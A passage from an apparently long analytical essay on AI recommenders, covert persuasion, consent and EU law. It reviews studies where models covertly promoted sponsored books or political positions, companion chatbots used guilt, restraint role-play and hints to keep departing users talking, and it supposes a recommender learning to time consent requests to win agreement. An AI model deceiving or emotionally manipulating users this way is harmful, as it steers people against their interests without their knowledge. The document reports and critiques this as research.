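|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

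Replacing the search page with a neutral chat made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance. When the models were told to persuade, about 34 more shoppers in every 100 took a sponsored book than with the neutral chat. Since 27 would have taken one anyway, nearly half of the other 73 switched. The five models did not differ reliably in how well they persuaded shoppers.

The models praised the sponsored books lavishly, but how they described the other books better predicted what shoppers chose. They attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly, and used about 67 more words to describe a sponsored book than an unsponsored one. They rarely made up claims. A film recommender could do the same, perhaps without saying anything false, by calling *Contact* a gripping story about exactly the questions you like and adding that *Arrival* is also available, though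 some people find it slow. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, these findings are correlations. Hesitant shoppers, for example, may have both prompted more caveats and been easier to sway.

Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive model and 15% of those whose model hid its aim reported any bias. Those who noticed bias could usually name the sponsored books. Hiding its aim made the model less influential, because it could not use some of its best tactics, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the neutral chat.

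After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 in the neutral chat, and by a negligible 1.2 on the search page. Five points is roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book, so most kept it again.

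Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created genuine conviction, but indifference would explain it about equally well. Most participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40, so they can't have cared much which book they got, and weak preferences are easy to change. Influencing a choice people care more about, such as which sofa to buy, would presumably be harder. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. The experiment therefore measures steering rather than harm, which would depend on whether a real shop promoted worse or more expensive products.

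### Whether labels and warnings help

More than half of the shoppers who got a warning and saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. This was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the labelled version ran a couple of weeks later, in the second experiment.

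Labels may have so little effect because they show shoppers which books are being promoted, but not that the model is describing the others unfavorably. The debriefing supports this explanation, since people who had already seen the labels were as put off by the full account as people who hadn't.

Fuller disclosure has worked better in politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, and by 13.1 with a prominent notice that the content came from an AI, which almost everyone already knew. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik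 and Rand (2026) found that a brief warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that the information they give may be selective, reduced persuasion by a similar 48%.

The shoppers were also warned, so the wording may not be the whole explanation. People who know that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion have a reason to resist, whereas a shopper who learns that a novel is sponsored can still want to read it.

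Disclosure is harder when a chatbot's behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the instructions given to their chatbot, but no instruction would tell a recommender to ask the nurse about his mother if it had learned to do so in training. Its developer could disclose only what the training rewarded, unless somebody had studied what the system learned from it.

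### Commissions on travel

Online travel agents earn more on some hotels and flights than on others, so an assistant that reduces a page of options to a sentence could favour the profitable ones. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. One language model, told that the agency earns a commission, writes a message recommending a trip. Another plays the traveller and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the trip seems. A fixed formula combines those ratings with the trip's value and price to decide whether the traveller accepts, and a cap tied to the traveller's budget limits how much the message can affect the decision. The test then repeats the process with a plain statement of the facts in place of the message, and measures steering as the difference in acceptance.

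Over 143 such pairs, the commission-aware message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points (a net gain of 11 trips) with one model as the traveller and by 3.50 points (5 trips) with another. The smaller increase could be due to chance at that sample size, but a run with 270 pairs gave a reliable increase of 2.96 points.

No human travellers took part, and Liu chose borderline cases in which a message could change the decision, so the effect on an ordinary mix of customers would probably be smaller. The factual version also contains no sales language, so the gap includes the effect of any enthusiastic description, whether or not a commission prompted it. *TourMart* is more useful as a design for an audit than as an estimate. An auditor with access to a real travel assistant could run the same comparison on it and add a message from an assistant told only to satisfy the customer.

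### Small effects on political views

Persuasion looks much weaker when it happens during ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and paid them to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks under hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

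| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert figure of 1 point is within the margin of error.

The chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even with these additions, 40% of the group never encountered it.

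The remarks had little effect even when users received them, so their rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result. Among people whom the instruction reached, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings encountered its arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

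The timing of the measurements favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. In a side experiment on the same platform, a shift in people's views of social media shrank by about 40% over three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would still be about six times as large as the covert effect.

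### Why a shop may have more influence

The book experiment differs from the political one in ways that all make it easier for the shop to influence people. A political chatbot has to wait until its subject is relevant to the conversation, but people who open a film recommender are already asking for a recommendation. The recommender also controls which options appear and how each is described, whereas the political chatbot could not stop its users from meeting opposing arguments elsewhere. And a shopper who has never heard of either of two novels has no existing opinion to change. Her preference for one of them needs to last only a minute, and nobody checks three weeks later whether she still holds it.

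These differences make it unsafe to apply the 1-point result to shopping, or the 61% to elections. Even among commercial choices, a model's influence appears to depend on what someone is buying. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model promoted one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two invented food supplements, while a comparison group read one-sided information on cards. With investments, the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to stake their own bonus money. With supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the cards did only when instructed to use manipulative tactics, and it didn't reliably get more people to spend their bonus.

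The study also casts doubt on judging a system's influence by counting manipulative phrases. On policy questions, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies with tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model more persuasive.

### Whether a profile adds persuasive force

A recommender's profile of its user could make it more persuasive than these experiments suggest, but the evidence is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that fitting political arguments to a person's demographic details or starting views made them only slightly more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic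 ones in both studies. A system that wrongly profiled the nurse as a young mother might therefore persuade him less than one with no profile of him.

Two advertising experiments have a similar gap, because they measured which advertisement people preferred and not what they bought. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by language models with ones written by human experts. In the first study, both tailored their advertisements to people high in openness or neuroticism, and the 400 participants preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time. In the second, the advertisements relied on general principles, such as citing an authority or saying that everyone is buying the product, and the 800 participants preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time. These results don't show whether general principles work better than tailoring, because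 neither study compared tailored advertisements with untailored ones.

Reviews can't yet settle how far conversational recommenders change what people choose. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies published up to May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between the models and humans. Only one of the studies tested personalisation.

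In *Sensed but Not Told*, a very small study by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received two involuntary signals, their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others.

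The comparison conversations lacked both the heart readings and the instructions, so the readings may have contributed little. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could have been more persuasive regardless of the readings. Giving the chatbot another person's readings would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. Developers have reason to test whether pauses and tone work the same way, but they can't estimate the size of that effect from this study.

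In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent they found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them, though personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

Most of these studies personalise the wording but keep the subject fixed, whereas a recommender also uses a user's profile to decide what to offer and when. The sponsored books were chosen at random, and a shop that promoted thrillers only to people who like them might do better than 61%. That would partly be good service, but a recommender could also use the profile to offer something expensive on the evening when a user is least likely to refuse. None of these experiments tested that kind of timing.

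### What training on people's reactions does

The best field evidence on training comes from advertising text, which involves no conversation. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model that rewrites advertisements for businesses. They built a reward model from past click rates and then used PPO, the method Yang and colleagues used for their film recommender. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model trained only to imitate good examples. If ads written with the imitation model got 30 clicks per 1,000 views, ads written with the new model would get about 32.

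The gain is modest, and some of it may have come from variety, because advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more ad versions for Facebook to choose from. The developers trained the model on clicks because purchases were too rare to learn from. The test shows that training on a reaction produces more of that reaction in real use, but not whether people bought different things or were happy with what they bought.

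Training can also target persuasion itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* used over 56,000 conversations to build a reward model that predicts how far a person's belief will move at each turn, and found that this kind of training can make models substantially more persuasive. People's reactions evidently contain enough information to learn persuasion from. Rewarding engagement is a different objective, though, and it can conflict with persuasion. When Velez and colleagues replayed users' messages with instructions to persuade openly, a reward model used as a proxy for users' preferences scored the replies well below the covert ones. Training on approval might therefore discourage lecturing without reducing subtler influence.

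Influence and engagement coincide most clearly when a user says goodbye, because anything that delays the departure raises the time spent. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. On each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used one.

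The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people. After a 15-minute chat, each participant said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
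| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper describes this as up to 14 times the engagement, although the message counts for the hint give nearly 16. People who saw the hint stayed about 80 seconds longer, and curiosity explained the effect. With the other tactics, people often wrote back because they were angry. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the user had said again that they were leaving, and many users were simply being polite. A system that measures success by counting messages would count the angry and polite replies as successes too.

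Training would easily produce such a tactic. The hint's effect on messages is so large that, by the rule of thumb used earlier, about nine people in each group would be enough to detect it, compared with the 210,000 needed to detect a model that exploits 2% of its users. Film recommenders could learn the same tactic, since the hint works like the promise of a surprise twist.

The audit can't show that training on engagement put these lines into the apps. Developers may have written them into the instructions, or the models may have copied clingy characters from fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, though it is the only one whose developers have described choosing replies by predicted engagement, in a 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues. Its methods may have changed since then.

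Companies also have a reason to avoid these tactics. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A developer who rewarded return visits instead of minutes of use might therefore train out farewells that plead with users or try to restrain them. Farewells that hint at one more thing to share could well survive, since they kept people longest and only about 4% of those who wrote back objected to them.

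## What meaningful consent would require

Few of the people who answered the chatbots' parting hints objected to them, but nobody had asked for their consent. Consent can make acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient agrees to surgery. If users really do consent to a recommender that measures how long they read and scores their moods, much of the privacy complaint and some of the manipulation complaint disappear.

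A yes can do this only if it meets four conditions:

- It is informed. The person understands what she is agreeing to, including any consequences that would affect her decision.
- It is specific. It covers a particular act or purpose and doesn't stretch to others.
- It is freely given. She could refuse without losing something she can't reasonably do without.
- It is revocable. She can change her mind later, and the other party then has to stop.

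The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, writes these conditions into law. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", given through a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR also lets companies process data on other legal grounds, so processing without valid consent isn't always illegal.

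### Four things to agree to

Suppose the nurse's recommender asks, "Help us improve your recommendations?" and he taps yes. The company might treat that tap as permission for four different acts:

| Act | What he would need to know | What he should still get if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording his behaviour | The app times how long each description stays on his screen | A recommender that uses only what he types |
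| Inferring his emotions | It guesses his mood from his words and pauses, and keeps the guess | Suggestions based on what he asks for |
| Training on the data | His pauses and mood scores will change how the model treats everyone | A model trained on other people's data |
| Influencing him with the result | Training rewarded the model for long conversations and brighter moods | A model trained for something else |

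He could sensibly accept some of these and refuse others. He might like the app to notice that he is low and offer *Paddington*, but not want the company to keep a record of his bad evenings. Someone else might happily donate her data for training but dislike any guessing about her mood.

Unlike the first three acts, the last doesn't depend on his data. Even if he refuses those three, his privacy settings can't protect him from a model trained on other people's data to ask worried users about their families because it keeps them talking longer.

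People can consent to influence. A user who tells a recommender "get me to watch fewer crime dramas" has agreed to some steering. She could even agree to steering she won't notice at the time, as a dieter might ask her husband to hide the biscuits. In both cases, the user has chosen the aim. The nurse agreed to better recommendations, but nothing on the screen told him that the model was trained to make conversations longer.

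### Inferences that nobody can list in advance

Splitting one vague question into four clear ones would help, but critics of consent think clearer wording isn't enough. Their first argument is that the nurse can't give informed consent to inference without knowing what the system might infer, and even the developer doesn't know that. A forty-second pause means little in January, but by June a better model may be able to combine it with other records and guess that someone in his family is ill, a possibility he couldn't have weighed in January.

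Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, made a broader version of this argument in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Privacy law mostly relies on companies telling people what they do with their data, and leaves people to manage the risks. Solove argues that even careful, well-informed people can't do this, because there are too many companies and because harm often comes from combining pieces of data that people gave away separately, each for a good reason. Someone who uses 30 services that change their terms twice a year would spend 15 hours a year reading the terms if each update took 15 minutes, and still wouldn't know what the services could learn by combining their data.

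Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum add two problems in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). First, a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, while a complete one is too long and technical for most people. Second, a few people's consent can expose everyone else. Suppose 1,000 of a recommender's 10,000 users let it study their moods, and it learns from them that people who ask for short, gentle films late in the evening often feel low. It can then make the same guess about the 9,000 who refused, from the requests they must make to get a film at all.

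The best reply is that people should consent to purposes instead of inferences. A patient consents to an operation without approving each stitch. Similarly, the nurse needn't approve each guess if the company uses its guesses only to find him a film tonight and then discards them. This also helps the 9,000, because if the company may use their requests only to choose films, it can't add "low mood" to their profiles.

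The reply works for narrow purposes that the company sticks to, but not for "improving our services", which could cover almost anything. Some people also object to an inference whatever its purpose, like the participant who disliked ChatGPT drawing conclusions about gender identity from legal records. A company could deal with most such cases by ruling out certain inferences, such as guesses about illness or sexuality, unless the user asks for them.

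### What a refusal costs

If refusing means losing the service, consent may show only that the person needed it. This is hardly oppressive with a film recommender, because the user can find a film some other way. It is more serious for people who turned to chatbots for emotional support because they couldn't afford a therapist.

Companies can offer an alternative version, either paid or without personalisation, but a paid version is only a partial answer. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, and someone who can't afford that reveals little about how she values her privacy by choosing the free plan. But nobody is entitled to a free film recommender, and a company that can't charge its users or advertise to them will have to close.

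A free version that works equally well but doesn't personalise is a better answer, since a user who refuses then loses only some relevance. Refusing to let her data be used for training needn't disadvantage her at all, because the developer can train on data from people who agree and give everyone the same model. Few users might agree if refusing had no downside, but if even 10% did, the developer would have signals from several times as many people as the 1–3% who are usually said to rate replies. Those who agree might be unusual, as raters are, so the developer would have to check that the model also served the others well.

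### Taking data back out of a model

The nurse may later regret consenting. Deleting his messages won't undo the training, because their effect on the model isn't confined to particular weights. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) reflects this difficulty. Under the policy, the company removes deleted data within 30 days, with exceptions that include data it has already separated from the user's account to improve its models.

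One remedy is to require companies to retrain their models regularly, using only data from people who still consent. If a company did this every three months, a withdrawal would take full effect within three months, and after six weeks on average. This would be very expensive for a large language model but much more realistic for a reward model or a small add-on, which might be where a recommender does most of its learning from engagement and mood. Machine unlearning might eventually make withdrawals cheaper to honor.

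Withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the law requires less than this objection implies. One person's data also makes very little difference to a model trained on millions of people, so whatever the model retains from the nurse's conversations may do him no harm unless someone can extract it. His stronger complaint is about what the model learned from people like him. If it learned from worried users how to keep such users talking, removing only his conversations would leave that pattern intact.

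Influence is harder to undo than data collection. A user who has acquired a taste for true crime from the service will still have it after she leaves and asks the service to delete all her data.

### When the recommender asks for consent

A recommender trained on people's reactions could also learn how to ask for permission. If the developer rewards it whenever a user switches on memory, it might learn to ask just after the nurse has written "Perfect, thank you", and to word the request as "Shall I remember this, so you don't have to explain it again when you're tired?" Everything in that question is true, but the recommender would use it because it gets users to agree, whether or not remembering is good for the nurse.

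This example is hypothetical, but it requires only the kind of learning that Williams and colleagues demonstrated with simulated users. Such learning would also make consent rates misleading. If 70% of users agree when the recommender asks in conversation and 30% agree when asked on a plain screen, the 40-point difference comes from how they were asked. A developer could run that comparison quite easily.

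The obvious remedy is a neutral consent screen. People write its text, the yes and no buttons look the same, and the company doesn't test versions to see which gets the most agreement. The screen appears at a fixed time, outside the conversation, and the recommender can't bring up consent or argue with a refusal.

It is hard to choose when to ask for consent. At sign-up, a user hasn't formed an attachment to the recommender, but she has little idea of what she will tell it. After a month she knows much better, but she may trust it more than she should. Asking at both times, with "no" as the default, would be reasonable, though slightly annoying.

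### Meta's use of conversations with its AI

Meta (2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts, videos and advertisements on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. It began notifying users on 7 October, and the change took effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and advertisements for boots.

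Users can adjust the advertisements they see, but they can keep their conversations out of the process only by not using the AI. However, conversations on WhatsApp don't affect other Meta accounts unless the user has linked them. Meta also says that it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements.

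That list would cover the illness of the nurse's mother. It doesn't mention debt, loneliness, a break-up or a new baby, any of which might interest an advertiser. The announcement also makes this promise only about advertisements, not about posts and videos.

Meta compares a chat about hiking to liking a page about hiking, and says many people expect their activity to shape what they see. The comparison works for hiking, but it is weaker for someone who asks the assistant how to tell her husband she has lost her job, because she hasn't shared that with anyone.

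On 30 October 2025, 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to investigate the plan and have it suspended. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that signed the request, published it as *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). The organisations wanted opt-in consent for adults and a complete ban on making money from minors' conversations. They also argued that a corporate blog post and an email with one brief sentence about the change did not properly inform anyone.

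Their most telling point is that many people had got used to confiding in Meta's AI assistant before they learned that it would help choose their advertisements. Meta launched its assistants in September 2023, and for two years its statements mentioned using conversations for training but not for advertising. Even if people had agreed to the use of their conversations for training, that consent wasn't specific to advertising.

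The letter hasn't changed the product. A year later, *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) lists no way to turn off Meta's practice. It lists the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea as exceptions, so Meta can evidently run an assistant without using chats this way, though revenue from other countries may help pay for it.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by late October they were available in 89 countries. They appear below answers on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI says that the ads don't affect the answers and that advertisers can't see conversations.

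OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that with personalisation on, the system can use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. Some reports say that the advertisements draw only on the current conversation, which is true only where personalisation is off or unavailable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats plays no part, "at least not yet". Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, noticed the same mistake in German coverage.

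| | Meta AI, most regions | ChatGPT, outside Europe | ChatGPT, European Economic Area and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can feed the advertisements | Typed and spoken conversations | The current chat and, by default, past chats and memory | The current chat, location, time of day and type of device |
| How to refuse personalisation | Don't use the AI | Turn off a setting | Nothing to refuse yet, and OpenAI says it will ask first |
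| What refusing costs | The assistant | Less relevant advertisements | Nothing |

The European arrangement comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Personalised advertising will start only after the user agrees, and someone who declines can keep the free service with generic advertisements. OpenAI relies on a legal ground other than consent for the generic advertisements, and no regulator had ruled on that when Cornelißen wrote. Elsewhere, personalisation is on by default until the user turns it off, which would not count as consent under the GDPR.

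A free user can also remove all advertisements, but then gets fewer messages and loses tools such as image generation. That seems a fair trade for someone choosing films, but it is less fair to someone who relies on the free plan for late-night support and may run out of messages.

Many users may also be uninformed. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two advertisements in ChatGPT to see how the targeting works. An advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to its users. The advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target these people. OpenAI's help page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" without explaining that they can include such lists. Even users who study their settings might not know that a shop had supplied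 their phone number.

In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI listed low dismissal rates among the encouraging signs from its trial. But dismissing an ad takes effort, so a low rate is a weak sign that users agree to the ads, just as not saving a film is a weak sign that someone dislikes it.

### Refusing to be training data

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six large American chatbot developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' conversations by default. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now offer settings to limit how they use conversations.

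Privacy settings differ in what users lose by refusing training. ChatGPT lets people refuse and keep their chat history. In 2025, turning off Gemini's activity setting stopped Google from training on future chats, but also from saving them to the user's history. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began asking users of its consumer plans for training data in August 2025. Its notice had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch, already on. Leaving the switch on also extended storage from 30 days to five years. The notice did show users the choice, but a neutral screen would have had the switch off or made users pick an answer.

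An opt-out like this isn't consent under the GDPR, because the user hasn't done anything to agree. It may still be a decent arrangement if people know about it and can use it easily. King told ABC News that outsiders can see very little of what companies do with conversations used for training, including what the companies remove first. That makes it hard for anyone to judge the consequences of leaving the switch on.

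These settings are also poorly suited to implicit signals. The opt-out in OpenAI's European policy applies to "Content", meaning the prompts, files and other material that a user provides. The policy lists usage data, such as what people view and do, as a separate category. OpenAI might not train on reading times at all, but a user who switches off training on her content can't assume she has also refused training on her behaviour. A recommender that learns from pauses and scrolling would need a separate switch with a plain label, perhaps "Learn from how I read".

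### Children and people in distress

A child may understand "the app remembers films you like" without understanding that a company can use her moods to train a model. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent to consent for a child under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. But a boy of 14 who asks for films about gay teenagers may not want his parents involved, and their consent doesn't show that the company's use of his conversation is good for him. For the most intimate data, the ban that the 36 organisations proposed would protect children better than parental consent does.

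Protecting children requires knowing which users are children. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies them partly by predicting age from implicit signals, such as the times someone uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. The predictions will be wrong about some people, but an adult who sees no advertisements by mistake suffers little harm. This seems a good use of inference, provided that the company uses the result only to protect children.

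People in distress are a different problem because most of them can make their own decisions. It would be insulting to tell a woman whose boyfriend has just left her that she can't choose her own privacy settings. But at that moment she may agree to anything that lets her keep talking, and regret it by morning. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about mental health, and Meta's exclusion of health topics may cover some of the same conversations. Those rules limit advertising, but they don't stop a company from asking her to share more data or training on what she writes.

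If the recommender follows a fixed rule of never asking for consent during a conversation, and consent expires after some months unless the user renews it, distressed users get the same protection as everyone else without anyone having to identify them. If the company instead tried to detect distress and withhold its consent requests, it would be inferring emotions to decide whether it may ask for permission to infer them.

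### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars think the law should rely less on users' choices and more on companies' obligations. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compares online companies to doctors and lawyers, who learn sensitive things about people and owe them loyalty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog develop the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under their proposal, a company that people trust with their data may not use it or design products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

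Under this duty, an investigator could look at what the company rewarded when training the nurse's recommender and ask whether keeping tired people up past midnight was in their interests. She wouldn't have to establish what the nurse understood when he tapped yes. The duty would also cover influence from a model trained on other people's data, which his consent settings didn't control.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Lina Khan and David Pozen, 2019) raises serious doubts about imposing a duty of loyalty to users on online companies. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a business that earns money by holding people's attention for advertisers has a conflict of interest built into its business model. Doctors, by contrast, don't usually earn more the longer their patients stay ill. A statute could resolve the conflict between duties to shareholders and duties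 to users, since companies already have to obey laws that cost their shareholders money. The conflict in the business model is harder to resolve. If the duty of loyalty prohibited it, some services would have to change how they make money, and if it didn't, the duty might do little more than reassure users.

The duty is also vague about what people's best interests are, so it raises the problem of paternalism again. A sensible version would let the man with heart disease ask for butter in his recipes, but would restrict the company's conflicts of interest. The assistant couldn't push butter in return for a dairy's payment or to keep him chatting.

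Loyalty can't replace consent completely, because the user still has to say what she wants. Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest how the two could fit together. In medicine, a patient's signature works because it waives a few specific protections, while the doctor's other obligations remain in force whatever the patient signs. Solove reaches a similar position in *Murky Consent* (2024), accepting that most privacy consent is partly a fiction and proposing that it give companies only a weak licence, subject to duties that include loyalty.

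OpenAI already makes one promise of this kind in its advertising principles: "We don't optimize for time spent." At present, users have to take that on trust, and OpenAI can change it. Under a duty of loyalty, a regulator could ask to see the reward used in training.

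## What the law forbids and permits

Neither the European Union (EU) nor the United States has a law specifically for conversational recommenders. Several broader laws apply to parts of what these systems do, and the EU is rewriting some of those laws. The following case involves most of them.

A woman in Lyon writes to the shopping assistant in a kitchenware shop's app: "Horrible week. I can't seem to care about anything. Anyway, my kettle's died." The assistant infers that she is in a low mood, asks what happened and chats with her for twenty minutes. It then recommends a €240 espresso machine, tells her she has earned something nice, and mentions a €35 kettle further down. She buys the espresso machine.

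The company trained the assistant on engagement, and its analysts have noticed that customers in a low mood spend more after a long chat. The customer is an adult, and everything the assistant told her about the machine was true. The shop sells only its own stock. The company never asked for her consent, and its privacy notice mentions only using interactions "to improve our services".

### Reading her mood

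A vague privacy notice is the easiest breach to prove. The GDPR requires a company to tell people what it uses their data for, and users cannot tell from "to improve our services" that the company scores their mood and uses the score to sell to them.

Even with a better notice, the company would need a legal ground for the scoring itself. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, preferences or behaviour, and a mood score fits that definition. Without consent, the company has two realistic grounds left.

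A shop could argue that it needs a customer's sentiment score to carry out its contract with her. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice limited this legal ground for processing data to cases where the processing is objectively indispensable to the contract. The score isn't indispensable to selling her a kettle, because the shop can do that without knowing how she feels.

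Otherwise the company could rely on its legitimate interests. This ground requires that the company has a legitimate aim, that the processing is necessary for that aim, and that the person's interests don't outweigh the company's. Making money can be a legitimate aim, as the Court accepted in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The last condition is harder to meet. In the Meta case, the Court held that people who use a free social network can't reasonably expect it to personalise advertising with their data without their consent. A customer who mentions a horrible week probably doesn't expect the shop to use that to sell her something more expensive. But Meta had combined data from many other websites and apps, while the shop used only what she typed to it, so a court might be more lenient with the shop.

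#### Whether low mood is health data

The GDPR gives stronger protection to some sensitive data, including data about physical or mental health. A company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process this data. It needs a specific exception, and for a shop the only likely one is explicit consent.

The Court interprets the sensitive categories broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because the name can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. In the Meta case, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so a mistaken label of "depressed" is also sensitive data.

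None of those cases involved mood. A stored label such as "depressed" is very probably health data, but "fed up tonight" probably isn't, because it reveals little about a person's health. Her message is harder to classify, since not caring about anything is a common symptom of depression. If the system records a low score every Thursday for two months, the company holds something close to a medical observation. Renaming the label "comfort shopper" wouldn't change its legal status, because the Court looks at what the data reveals.

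The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Recommending an espresso machine doesn't normally have such effects. However, the European data-protection authorities accept in their guidelines that targeted advertising sometimes can, especially if the company uses what it knows about a person's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. If the assistant had offered her credit to buy the machine, the restriction would have been more likely to apply.

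### Training on her behaviour

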